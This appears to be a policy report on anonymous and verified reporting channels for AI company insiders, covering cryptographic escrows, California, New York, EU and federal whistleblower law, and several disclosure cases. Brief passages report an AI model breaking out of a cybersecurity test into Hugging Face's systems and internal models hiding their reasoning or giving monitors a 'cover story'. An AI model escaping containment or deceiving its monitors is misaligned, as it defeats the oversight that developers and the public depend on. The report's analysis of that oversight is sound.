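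The company may also have reason to suspect some people more than others. Suppose one of the six had objected at the meeting, and the company considered that person ten times as likely to be the author as each of the other five. It would then put the probability that this person wrote the report at 10/15, or about 67 per cent. Access logs or writing style could narrow the search further. Reports that can be linked to the same author are riskier still. If one report reveals that the author belongs to a team of 40 and another that they attended a company meeting of 25, perhaps only three people fit both.

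A ring of the eight testers would show that the author was in a position to know about the test, provided the office could confirm who the testers were, whereas a ring of all 3,000 staff would show only that the author works for the company. If the letter already describes what happened on day four, the company would learn little from the smaller ring that it couldn't work out for itself. The employee should still send the ring only to the office, because publishing it would give everyone the eight names.

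Even with the smaller ring, the proof does not show whether the report is sincere or correct. Suppose that in the month when an office received 10 true and 490 false reports, outsiders wrote 470 of the false ones. If the office accepted only reports with proof of employment, it would have 10 true reports and 20 false ones, and precision would rise from 2 to 33 per cent. If three of the honest employees were afraid to use the tool, the office would have 7 true reports and precision would be 26 per cent. Either way, the remaining false reports would come from real employees, and a report invented by a malicious employee would carry as valid a proof as any other.

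Strictly requiring proof of employment would also exclude people outside the company, whose tips have often earned SEC awards. Users may be the first to see a chatbot encourage self-harm, and outside evaluators may find dangers that the company's staff missed. An evaluation firm could issue credentials to its staff, but a team of five would give its members little anonymity. Users usually have no credential, although they may have conversation logs. An office that can examine 25 reports a month could use proof of employment to decide which 20 to read first, and pick the other five at random from the reports without it.

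## Holding allegations until others corroborate them

An *information escrow* is a service for employees who are afraid of being the only accuser, a fear that proof of employment does little to ease. It keeps an allegation sealed until a second person names the same wrongdoer, then passes it on.

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) develops the idea mainly for reporting sexual harassment at universities. A student deposits an allegation against a professor with an independent agent, who tells nobody unless another student names the same professor. The agent then sends both allegations to the university. A student who tires of waiting can still complain directly.

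This removes the fear of going first and finding that nobody follows. It also helps students who are unsure whether the professor's conduct was wrong, because a match shows that somebody else objected to it. Since neither student knows that the other has filed, the second cannot be copying the first. In *A Terrible Human Problem*, Doleac (2026) likewise argues that independent reports against the same person can make each one more credible.

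The student may still fear retaliation, because the university learns both names when the agent releases the allegations, and the professor may retaliate against both accusers. Until then, the student has to trust the agent to keep a secret that the professor has a strong motive to learn.

### What a second report is worth

Suppose five employees witnessed a real offence, and each has a 40 per cent chance of filing a report, independently of the others. If nothing happened, each of the company's 50 staff has a 1 per cent chance of filing a false report. An escrow that needs two reports then releases a true allegation with probability:

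*1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.66*

The first term subtracted is the chance that nobody files, and the second is the chance that exactly one person does. The same method gives the other figures.

| Reports needed | Chance of release if true | Chance of release if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.014 | 23 |

Requiring a second report makes a release much better evidence, but it also raises the share of true cases that stay sealed from 8 to 34 per cent. An escrow can make up this loss by encouraging more witnesses to file. In this example, each witness's chance of filing would have to rise from 40 to about 61 per cent.

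Ayres and Unkovic simulated this trade-off for professors who harass between one and four students. They chose their figures by informally asking professors and students, so the results are only illustrative. They assumed that 10 per cent of victims would complain directly if there were no escrow. With an escrow, 15 per cent of the silent victims would use it, but so would 5 per cent of those who would have complained directly. The chance that a harasser faced an investigation rose from 27 to 31 per cent, although the escrow never released 74 per cent of its deposits. When it required three allegations, it never released 97 per cent, and investigations were slightly rarer than without an escrow. An escrow also reduced investigations slightly if 70 per cent of victims would have complained directly, and it always made investigations less likely for professors who had harassed only one student.

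### Two accounts are enough

These gains depend on the reports being independent. With a threshold of two, one person with two accounts, or two colleagues who agree on a story, can trigger a release. If there is a 20 per cent chance of such an attack, whether or not the allegation is true, the chance of release becomes 0.73 for a true allegation and 0.27 for a false one. The likelihood ratio falls from 7.4 to 2.7, not much better than the 2.3 for a single report without an attack.

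Raising the threshold to three would make matters worse if the attacker could get a third account. The ratio would fall to about 2.2, because the attacker would always reach the threshold, but honest witnesses often would not.

The accused can also use a false report as a *probe*. If a manager files a report against himself while a real one is waiting, the match may reveal who wrote the real one. In the example, if the manager had committed the offence, at least one real report would be waiting 92 per cent of the time.

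### Matching reports that nobody can read

Callisto, an American non-profit, runs an escrow for survivors of sexual assault. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe how it can match reports that its own staff cannot read:

1. The user enters something that identifies the accused, such as a phone number.
2. The user's browser and Callisto's key servers together convert it into a long, random-looking number. The same phone number always gives the same result, but the servers never see the phone number.
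3. From the result, the browser calculates a matching tag and a straight line. The height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is a secret key that can unlock the report.
4. The browser sends Callisto the tag, the encrypted report and one encrypted point on the line, which depends on the user's account.
5. If two reports have the same tag, an outside lawyer uses their two points to work out the line and unlock both reports.

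Suppose the line is *y = 3x + 7*, so the key is 7. Account 2 supplies the point (2, 13) and account 5 supplies (5, 22). The lawyer can calculate the slope, (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, and then the key, 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line that passes through it. Filing twice from one account doesn't help, because it supplies the same point again.

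Callisto gives the keys to lawyers partly to protect reports from subpoenas. A court cannot make Callisto's staff decrypt reports if the staff have no key, and attorney-client privilege protects what the lawyers read.

Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin (2019), in *Cryptography for #MeToo*, identified three weaknesses. A user could file under an invented identity or somebody else's. A user working with whoever runs the database could count the reports against a particular person. And a key server could see when each user filed, which might be revealing if they filed soon after an assault.

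Their alternative, WhoToo, requires users to register with an official document, staff card or student card. Each user signs accusations with a group signature, and several servers share the group manager's power to identify accusers. The servers use this power only once enough people have accused the same person.

To count accusations without reading them, WhoToo treats each name as a number and builds a polynomial. If two people have accused person 4 and one has accused person 7, the polynomial is:

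*F(x) = (x − 4)²(x − 7)*

The polynomial's derivative is 0 at *x* = 4 and 9 at *x* = 7. The zero shows that at least two people have accused person 4. The servers do the calculation on encrypted numbers, which reveals to them only whether the accusations have reached the threshold.

*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) describes an escrow that lets each reporter choose a threshold, the minimum number of reports, including their own, that must be released together. If three people accuse the same person and choose thresholds of 2, 3 and 5, the escrow releases nothing. If a fourth then files with a threshold of 3, it releases the reports with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3, and keeps the one with a threshold of 5 sealed. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer might want 50 or more corroborators, because two employees may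 be nearly as vulnerable as one.

| | Callisto's 2018 design | WhoToo | Secure allegation escrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports needed | Two | A fixed number, such as three | Each reporter chooses |
| Identity check | Invitation and email address | Registration with a trusted authority | Certificate from an employer, university or other body |
| Who must be trusted | The lawyers, and at least one of two key servers | The registration authority and enough of the servers | The certifying body and more than half of the escrow's operators |
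| Who learns the names after a match | The lawyers | A counsellor | A designated authority |
| Security analysis | Informal | Formal model | Formal proof |

The formal analyses concern secrecy and accountability. In WhoToo and Arun and colleagues' system, a match means that enough registered people named the same person, but they may have lied or coordinated. Kuykendall and colleagues acknowledge that a guilty man could probe for other reports by asking two registered friends to accuse him. They rely on the threat of punishment to deter the friends, whose names a match would reveal. In Arun and colleagues' system, a probe can detect only reports that would be released together with it, so an attacker can't stay hidden by choosing a very high threshold.

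Rajan and colleagues rejected registration because a list of registered people, like a list of people who ask for credentials, could reveal likely users. Arun and colleagues would have a company register all its employees when they join. Rajan and colleagues also doubt that users would trust a group of separate operators, since it would be hard to tell who was responsible if something went wrong. They also think it unreasonable to ask distressed people to choose a threshold.

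### Callisto in practice

Callisto first offered its service through universities. Its *2017-2018 Academic Year Report* (2018) covers institutions with 162,000 students. Users put 30.1 per cent of their completed records into the escrow and sent 13.7 per cent to their school. Of the records in the escrow, 15 per cent matched that year, and 10 per cent had matched since 2015. At least in those first few years, Callisto's escrow left a larger share of reports sealed than Ayres and Unkovic's simulation did.

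Callisto also found that survivors who visited its website were six times more likely to report an assault to their school or the police than those who didn't. This doesn't show that the website caused the difference, because those who visited were probably already considering a report.

Callisto ended its partnerships with universities in 2019 and began to serve survivors directly, according to its *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. By the end of the 2021–22 academic year, its new tools were available to more than half a million students on 38 campuses. In autumn 2023 it opened Callisto Vault to every American college. Callisto's *Our Impact* mentions matches among three or more survivors and between people on opposite coasts, but gives no match rate.

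When reports matched, the original service sent them to the university. Now, with Callisto Vault, a lawyer reviews the match and contacts each survivor separately. The survivors then decide whether to meet, report the assault or do nothing. This gives them a second chance to back out and the lawyer a chance to spot a false report.

That check is necessary because assailants often enter their own social media details into Callisto's matching system, according to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026), who drew on conversations with Callisto's chief executive. People have also uploaded terabytes of data to raise Callisto's costs, so it no longer accepts attachments. Callisto requires a working university email address to open an account, which keeps out most strangers but wouldn't stop someone with addresses at two universities.

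### What two AI reports would have in common

Callisto can match reports by the accused person's phone number because each report accuses a person. But an employee who saw a manager stop a safety test may be more worried about the company's practice of cutting tests short than about the manager. If one tester files this under "shortened evaluation" and another under "misleading safety summary", software will not match the two reports.

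Matching reports by company name alone would be far too loose. If each of a company's 3,000 staff had a 1 in 1,000 chance of filing a safety report in a given year, the escrow would receive at least two reports in about 80 per cent of years, even if the reports were unrelated.

A form could instead ask for the company, the model and a practice chosen from a short list, and a trained person could compare reports that nearly match. But that person would have to be able to read the reports. Short lists would also weaken Callisto's kind of encryption, because anyone who stole the key servers' secret could quickly try every combination of answers.

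Ayres and Unkovic consider matching complaints about different people in one department, but tentatively advise against this because it would complicate the system. They also warn about matching allegations of very different severity. If one employee alleges that a manager falsified test results and another alleges that the same manager filed a form late, releasing both would leave the first employee almost as exposed as if they had reported alone.

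### When only eight people know

The stopped test had eight witnesses. If each had a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, an ordinary channel would receive at least one report 57 per cent of the time, but an escrow would find a match only 19 per cent of the time. To do as well as the ordinary channel, the escrow would have to raise each witness's chance of filing to about 23 per cent. That is possible if witnesses keep quiet because they fear being alone. A threshold of 50 could never be reached with only eight witnesses.

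The eight testers also work together and may share a mistake, so a match between two of them could be much weaker evidence than the likelihood ratio of 7.4 suggests. Once the company learned of the match, it would be looking for two people among eight.

Even publishing the number of sealed reports could expose someone. Ayres and Unkovic point out that a professor learns very little when a university's total rises by one, but a law professor may learn a great deal if the law school's total does so soon after an incident. An AI escrow could publish totals for the whole industry twice a year, but not for each testing team.

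### Warnings that cannot wait

Delay is a greater problem for a warning than for a report of past misconduct. Suppose one tester files immediately and each of the other seven has a 5 per cent chance of filing in any week. The first report has a 49 per cent chance of still being sealed after two weeks. The company may already have released the model by then. With encryption like Callisto's, nobody could read even an urgent report until another tester filed.

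The escrow could let the employee set a deadline, such as the day before the planned release. If no match had arrived by then, the system would prompt the employee to decide whether to send the report without one. The employee would still face the original fear, but would not have to keep track of the time left.

Alternatively, the office could read every report on arrival and promise not to approach the company until it received a second, unless the danger was urgent. This would be a confidential channel with a rule about when to act. Unlike matching software, the office could recognise when two reports described the same practice, and it could look for evidence elsewhere while it waited.

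The office would have to keep taking single reports seriously, whichever design it chose. Ayres and Unkovic worry that once an escrow exists, authorities may start ignoring anyone who complains alone. That would be especially harmful in AI companies, where sometimes only one person knows about a problem and is willing to report it.

An escrow would work better for a problem that recurs over months in separate teams. If an executive repeatedly pressed teams to shorten their tests, each team might think its case was an exception. More people could file than if eight colleagues had seen the same event, and their reports would be more independent. They would also learn from a match that the problem went beyond their own team.

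## Current channels for AI incidents and concerns

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns about risk with their boards, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The signatories accepted that once an adequate process existed, employees should try it before going public.

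The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asks AI companies for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns but does not define the term. It could mean that employees can check that nobody can identify them, or that recipients can check that an unnamed author is an insider. Ring signatures and anonymous credentials could largely provide both, but neither California nor the European Union requires anyone to offer them.

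### The internal channel California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires the largest AI companies to give some of their staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The requirement applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that only OpenAI was publicly known to meet both conditions in January 2026. Companies have trained larger models since, so more of them probably meet the conditions now.

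The channel is for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI points out that this definition could cover a few members of a safety team or everyone who works on information security. The eight people who knew about the stopped test would probably qualify.

To use the channel, an employee only has to believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. If the employee is anonymous, the company needs a way to reply without learning who they are, such as a hotline with a PIN. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

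The company still investigates itself. SB 53 does not require the company to check that the author of an anonymous report works there, and it sets no penalty for false reports.

The law also lets more people use the channel than it protects. An employee can report in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause to believe" the report. For example, a tester who honestly misreads a log that any colleague would have read correctly may use the channel, but has no claim under this part of the law if the company identifies and dismisses them. LawAI lists this mismatch among the law's weaknesses.

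### What the employee could report in California

The employee who saw a manager stop a safety test could also report this to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. SB 53 would protect the employee in one of two ways.

The first is to report a danger. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A fear that criminals will direct the model to attack hospitals falls outside the definition, however much damage they might do. The law also requires the risk to be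 "foreseeable and material" but sets no minimum probability. LawAI worries that employees who cannot work out whether a danger is large enough will stay silent.

The second way is to report a violation, which will often be easier. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and must not make materially false statements about these risks. If a developer promised two weeks of testing in its framework, stopping on day four might break the law. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells a government agency about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation, whether or not they are a "covered employee" under SB 53.

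But companies write their own frameworks, so a company that promises only "appropriate testing" could argue that four days were enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California faces. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards in November. State standards would give investigators a firmer basis for judging a company's conduct.

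If the company retaliates, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. This is a strong protection in court, but the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. LawAI also notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

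### California's incident portal

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which handles the state's disaster response, collects reports of critical safety incidents. Companies must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Members of the public can report through the same portal. SB 53 requires a report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model in use inside the company, but not the reporter's name. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes submissions as confidential. The law doesn't require the office to reply.

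Cal OES must review reports from companies, but can choose whether to review reports from the public. This keeps its staff from being overwhelmed, but it ranks reports by who sent them rather than by the evidence they contain. An outside researcher with detailed logs has no more right to a review than someone with a vague suspicion. *Trust but Verify* treats how to sort incident information as an open question.

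SB 53's list of protected recipients for warnings about dangers includes the Attorney General and federal authorities but not Cal OES, so an employee could easily warn the wrong office. The general whistleblower law protects an employee who reports a violation to Cal OES, but it may not protect one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

The portal is also poorly suited to near misses. Most of the incidents it covers involve actual harm, and a model's escape from control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first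 rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the incident.

People outside the government cannot yet tell how many reports Cal OES or the Attorney General receives. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. Each office must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists no earlier report from Cal OES. The totals will cover only reports that the offices have reviewed. If companies filed 12 reports and the public filed 3,000, and Cal OES reviewed all 12 company reports but only 50 from the public, its total would be 62. That total could rise the next year because Cal OES had hired more staff to review reports, even if it had received no more of them.

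### Europe's whistleblower tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a company that provides such models can submit reports in any official EU language and remain anonymous. An encrypted inbox lets the office ask them questions and update them on their report.

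The tool is for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Ending a test early could therefore be a breach even if the company never promised to test for a fixed number of days.

For its first eight months or so, the tool offered secrecy without full legal protection. Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, took effect only on 2 August 2026. Until then, the directive protected a whistleblower only if the breach also fell under an area it already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

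The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it, including those who reported anonymously and were later identified. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods. An employee in San Francisco can use the tool, but European employment law would usually not stop a Californian company from dismissing them.

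| | SB 53 internal channel | California's incident portal | EU AI Office tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Covered employees | Companies and the public | People with a professional link to a model provider |
| Can the author stay anonymous? | Yes | The law doesn't require a name; Cal OES promises confidentiality | Yes |
| Who checks the report | The company | Cal OES, which may skip the public's reports | The AI Office |
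| Replies | Monthly updates | Not required | Yes, through an inbox |
| Knowingly false reports | No penalty in SB 53 | No penalty in SB 53 for the public | Penalties under national law |

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

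For employees in these states, older whistleblower laws may matter more. New York's law covers both employees and contractors. It protects those who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. According to LawAI, a threat of significant harm to one person can be enough. Illinois law requires only a "good faith belief" in such a danger. A tester in New York who feared that a model might kill ten people would have protection that a colleague in San Francisco lacks.

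### The federal bill

No American federal law protects AI employees in general. Senator Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) described two other routes. Grassley and Senator Coons had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and a draft called the Great American AI Act contained its own version.

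The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe that they are reporting one of three things:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology; or
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The last of these describes the stopped test well. The employee would only have to show that they reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific and that the company had not dealt with it properly. They would not have to show that the model would hurt more than 50 people.

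A whistleblower who won a case would get their job back, double back pay, and compensation, including legal costs. Companies could not use contracts to remove these rights or to force disputes into private arbitration.

The bill would protect people who go to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers, but it would not give any office the job of receiving AI reports, let alone anonymous ones. It would also offer little to an employee who wants to stay anonymous after retaliation, because to seek compensation they would first have to file a complaint with the Department of Labor, which would notify the employer.

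### What companies and support groups offer

When AIWI began a campaign in 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, OpenAI was the only leading company that had published its full policy. Anthropic had committed in its 2024 safety policy to letting staff anonymously report breaches of that policy to the executive responsible for it. SB 53 has since required the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which was previously voluntary. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises the law but credits it with recognising that employees need a secure channel and should know their rights.

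The 2024 letter called for channels to a company's directors, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Concerns raised through these channels reach the company's directors, at least in summary, and reports made through Europe's tool go to a regulator. The independent organisation is still largely missing, since no government has set one up with the power to demand a company's records. Two non-profits fill part of the gap.

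AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders who are unsure whether they have anything to report ask independent experts a question without giving a name or sharing confidential information. The tester might ask whether four days is a normal length for a cyberattack evaluation. AIWI has less need than a regulator to verify who is asking. An impostor could waste an expert's time, but the answer goes back to the person who asked and does not accuse anyone or start an investigation.

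Psst offers legal help and an escrow that it calls a "safe". Unlike Third Opinion, Psst may pass on an accusation, so it needs to know whether the accuser is an insider. The tests it developed with Harvard could provide evidence of this. Neither group can compel a company to answer.

### Public incident collections

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. It accepts submissions from anyone, including people who give no name, but a submission normally links to something already public, such as a news article. Editors check that the submission describes an alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system, and decide whether it belongs with an incident already in the database. They don't interview witnesses or inspect company logs.

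The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead of submissions. It collects news articles from around the world, picks out those that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard, and groups articles about the same event.

Both collections can repeat a newspaper's mistake. If they both list a case because of the same article, the second listing adds no evidence. Duplicates are a particular problem for automated grouping, because two reports of one chatbot failure may give different dates or name different companies, and software may record them as two incidents. Software may also merge two similar frauds into one. Human editors can correct these errors, but they still have to decide whether a hundred scams that use the same cloned voice count as one incident or a hundred.

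These collections are least useful for learning what only insiders know. A safety test that a manager stopped early would appear in neither until somebody made it public. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. California's first annual reports may change this a little, but they will contain only aggregated information.

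### How wide should protection be?

The main legal dispute is whether to protect someone who warns of a danger that involves no violation of the law. The current laws and the federal bill differ on this, and on how sure the person reporting has to be.

| Law | Whom it protects | Standard of belief | Does a lawful danger count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | Reasonable cause | Only above its catastrophic threshold |
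| California's general law | All employees | Reasonable cause | No |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Reasonable belief | Yes |
| Illinois's general law | All employees | Good faith | Yes |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Reasonable grounds | No, unless it defeats the purpose of the rules |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Reasonable belief | Yes |

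Sayidali and colleagues favour wide protection because many serious AI risks are not yet illegal. One of them, Koch, runs AIWI, so they are advocates as well as analysts. They imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that the model might break out of its test and had warned the government. It is unclear whether any current law would have protected that person. They answer the worry that "danger" is too vague by pointing out that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers, so courts already have experience with the phrase.

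In another example from LawAI, a company's tests show that a model can guide terrorists in building and using conventional explosives. Attacks that use such guidance could kill hundreds of people, but this kind of help is not on SB 53's list.

One argument for narrower protection is that broad protection could expose trade secrets. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model or research secrets by hiring an employee who had access to them. Criminals or foreign governments might also learn from public disclosures how to reproduce a dangerous capability. LawAI supports protecting warnings about dangers that break no law, but suggests that a secure government office to receive reports could ease these concerns, especially if the law protected only reports made there.

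The federal bill partly addresses the objection because it does not protect disclosures to journalists or competitors. But it protects disclosures to any member of Congress, and hundreds of congressional offices are harder to secure than one specialist office.

Trade secret law creates a further gap. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reveals secret test results to warn of a danger that breaks no law may therefore be sued over the secrets, even if a whistleblower law protects them from dismissal. A law meant to encourage such warnings would need to extend the immunity to them, perhaps only for disclosures to a designated office.

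The other objection is that wide protection will attract baseless claims. The Hamburg experiment gives this some support, since false complaints became more common when managers could not punish anyone who had complained. But the game protected even deliberate liars, who are not covered by a reasonable-belief standard. The harder case is an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work and raises a plausible but weak concern. Under SB 53's burden of proof, the company might keep the employee on to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win.

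Narrow protection also has drawbacks. According to a legislative analysis, late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that such changes weakened safeguards critics had sought. LawAI accepts that limiting protection to staff who manage serious risks may produce better-informed reports. But AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, and these contractors may know as much about a danger as any employee. Excluding them reduces the number of reports more than it improves their accuracy.

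## Anonymous and named disclosures from AI companies

Regulators and company hotlines keep most reports secret, so outsiders can mainly study disclosures that reached the press. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* draws on 30 selected anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026 and describes 16 that it connects with AI safety. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. In most of the 16 cases, insiders went to journalists.

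AIWI points out that these cases outnumber all the named ones it documented over nearly a decade, and concludes that anonymous reporting has become far more common. This is weak evidence of a trend, because AIWI picked the cases and doesn't explain how. Its categories are also loose. One of the 16 cases is about slow progress on building data centres. Another, about subpoenas that OpenAI sent to non-profits, relies largely on named people.

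The collection also contains only published stories, so it can show what successful anonymous disclosures look like but not what share of anonymous tips are true. If journalists received 100 tips about AI companies and published 16 true ones, the collection would look the same whether 80 of the tips were false or only 5.

Some of the consequences AIWI lists may have had other causes. In February 2026, French police raided xAI's offices days after the Washington Post published former employees' accounts of ignored safety problems. But AIWI's entries suggest that a French criminal investigation was already under way, so the police may have planned the raid before the article appeared.

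### What the reporter knows

A reporter usually knows who an unnamed source is, and can confirm the source's job, ask how they know what they claim, request documents and put the allegation to the company. The reporter can also make sure that eight sources are eight different people, which prevents a simple Sybil attack. The company can still try to identify the source, as OpenAI reportedly did with a custom version of ChatGPT.

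Readers see only the published account, which often attributes claims to "people familiar with the matter". That phrase could describe someone who ran a test or someone who heard about it from a colleague, and the difference can matter more than the number of sources. If an independent first-hand account is three times as likely when an allegation is true as when it is false, eight such accounts have a combined likelihood ratio of 3⁸, or 6,561. If six of the eight people are only repeating what the other two told them, the ratio is 3², or 9.

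The reporter can find out which it is by questioning each source. Readers have to trust that the reporter did so. Their main reason for trusting this is that a false story would damage the news organisation's reputation.

### A document, eight people and two dozen people

Three anonymous disclosures show how much the type of support matters.

| | Meta's chatbot policy | OpenAI's testing time | Unreleased models |
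|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Reuters, August 2025 | Financial Times, April 2025 | Axios, November 2026 |
| Sources | One Meta employee | Eight people familiar with the testing | More than two dozen people |
| Main support | A 200-page internal document | Personal accounts | Personal accounts and public statements by company leaders |
| Confirmation | Meta confirmed that the document existed | METR, an outside evaluator, supported the account | Neither company's published reply disputed the main claim |
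| What followed | Meta revised the policy, and a Senate investigation opened | Scrutiny from Congress | Too recent to judge |

The Meta story had the fewest sources but the strongest support. According to AIWI, Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved a policy that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children and, with a disclaimer, give false medical information. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Because the company had every reason to expose a forgery, readers no longer had to trust the employee or Reuters. The attorneys general of 44 states then wrote to AI companies.

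A document like this may also protect its source better than an account of a meeting would, because several departments had approved the policy and many people had probably seen it. However, the document could only prove what Meta's rules allowed. Finding out how often chatbots behaved this way would have required examining their conversations.

The Financial Times story closely resembles the example of the stopped test. Its sources, including one tester of OpenAI's o3 model, alleged that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days and had tested earlier versions of models than the ones it released. The testers said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into an earlier, six-month evaluation. That detail makes the warning more persuasive because it gives a specific reason to think a few days might not be enough.

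METR's support is valuable because METR did not depend on the newspaper's sources. But an outside evaluator knows best how much time it had, and may not know how long the company's staff spent on testing. AIWI's summary omits OpenAI's reply, so it is a poor basis for judging the dispute. OpenAI could have settled the factual part of the dispute by publishing the dates of its tests and the versions it used. Whether the remaining tests were good enough is a matter of expert judgement, because automation can make a short test more thorough than an older, longer one.

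In the Axios article, Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some sources also said these models hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a "cover story".

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that the company might hold back even at a cost and had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. These replies are consistent with the sources' worries, but neither company confirmed how many employees share them. Two dozen people, some from outside the two companies, can't establish that number either. An anonymous survey of staff would be a better way to find out. By contrast, an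 expert with access to the models' records could directly test the claim about hidden reasoning.

### Jacob Coxon and the New York hearing

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

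Because Coxon gave his name, readers could learn where he had worked and what he stood to gain. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his shares vested. He still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but Coxon lost his shares by resigning, not by giving his name. An anonymous source could have kept the job and the shares.

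Colleagues could also respond to Coxon publicly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger's reply made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disaffected employee. It also showed that at least one senior person at Anthropic felt able to voice such fears openly, though junior staff may not feel as secure.

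Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. Readers of this concern report could not determine from its author's identity whether the forecast was right.

On 5 October, Coxon testified voluntarily before the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three" (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Even well-placed people who speak under their own names can give quite different odds, though these two may not have meant exactly the same thing.

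Other parts of the testimony were easier to verify. Coxon said AI now writes most of the code at these companies and people no longer check it very carefully. Records of code reviews could show whether he was right.

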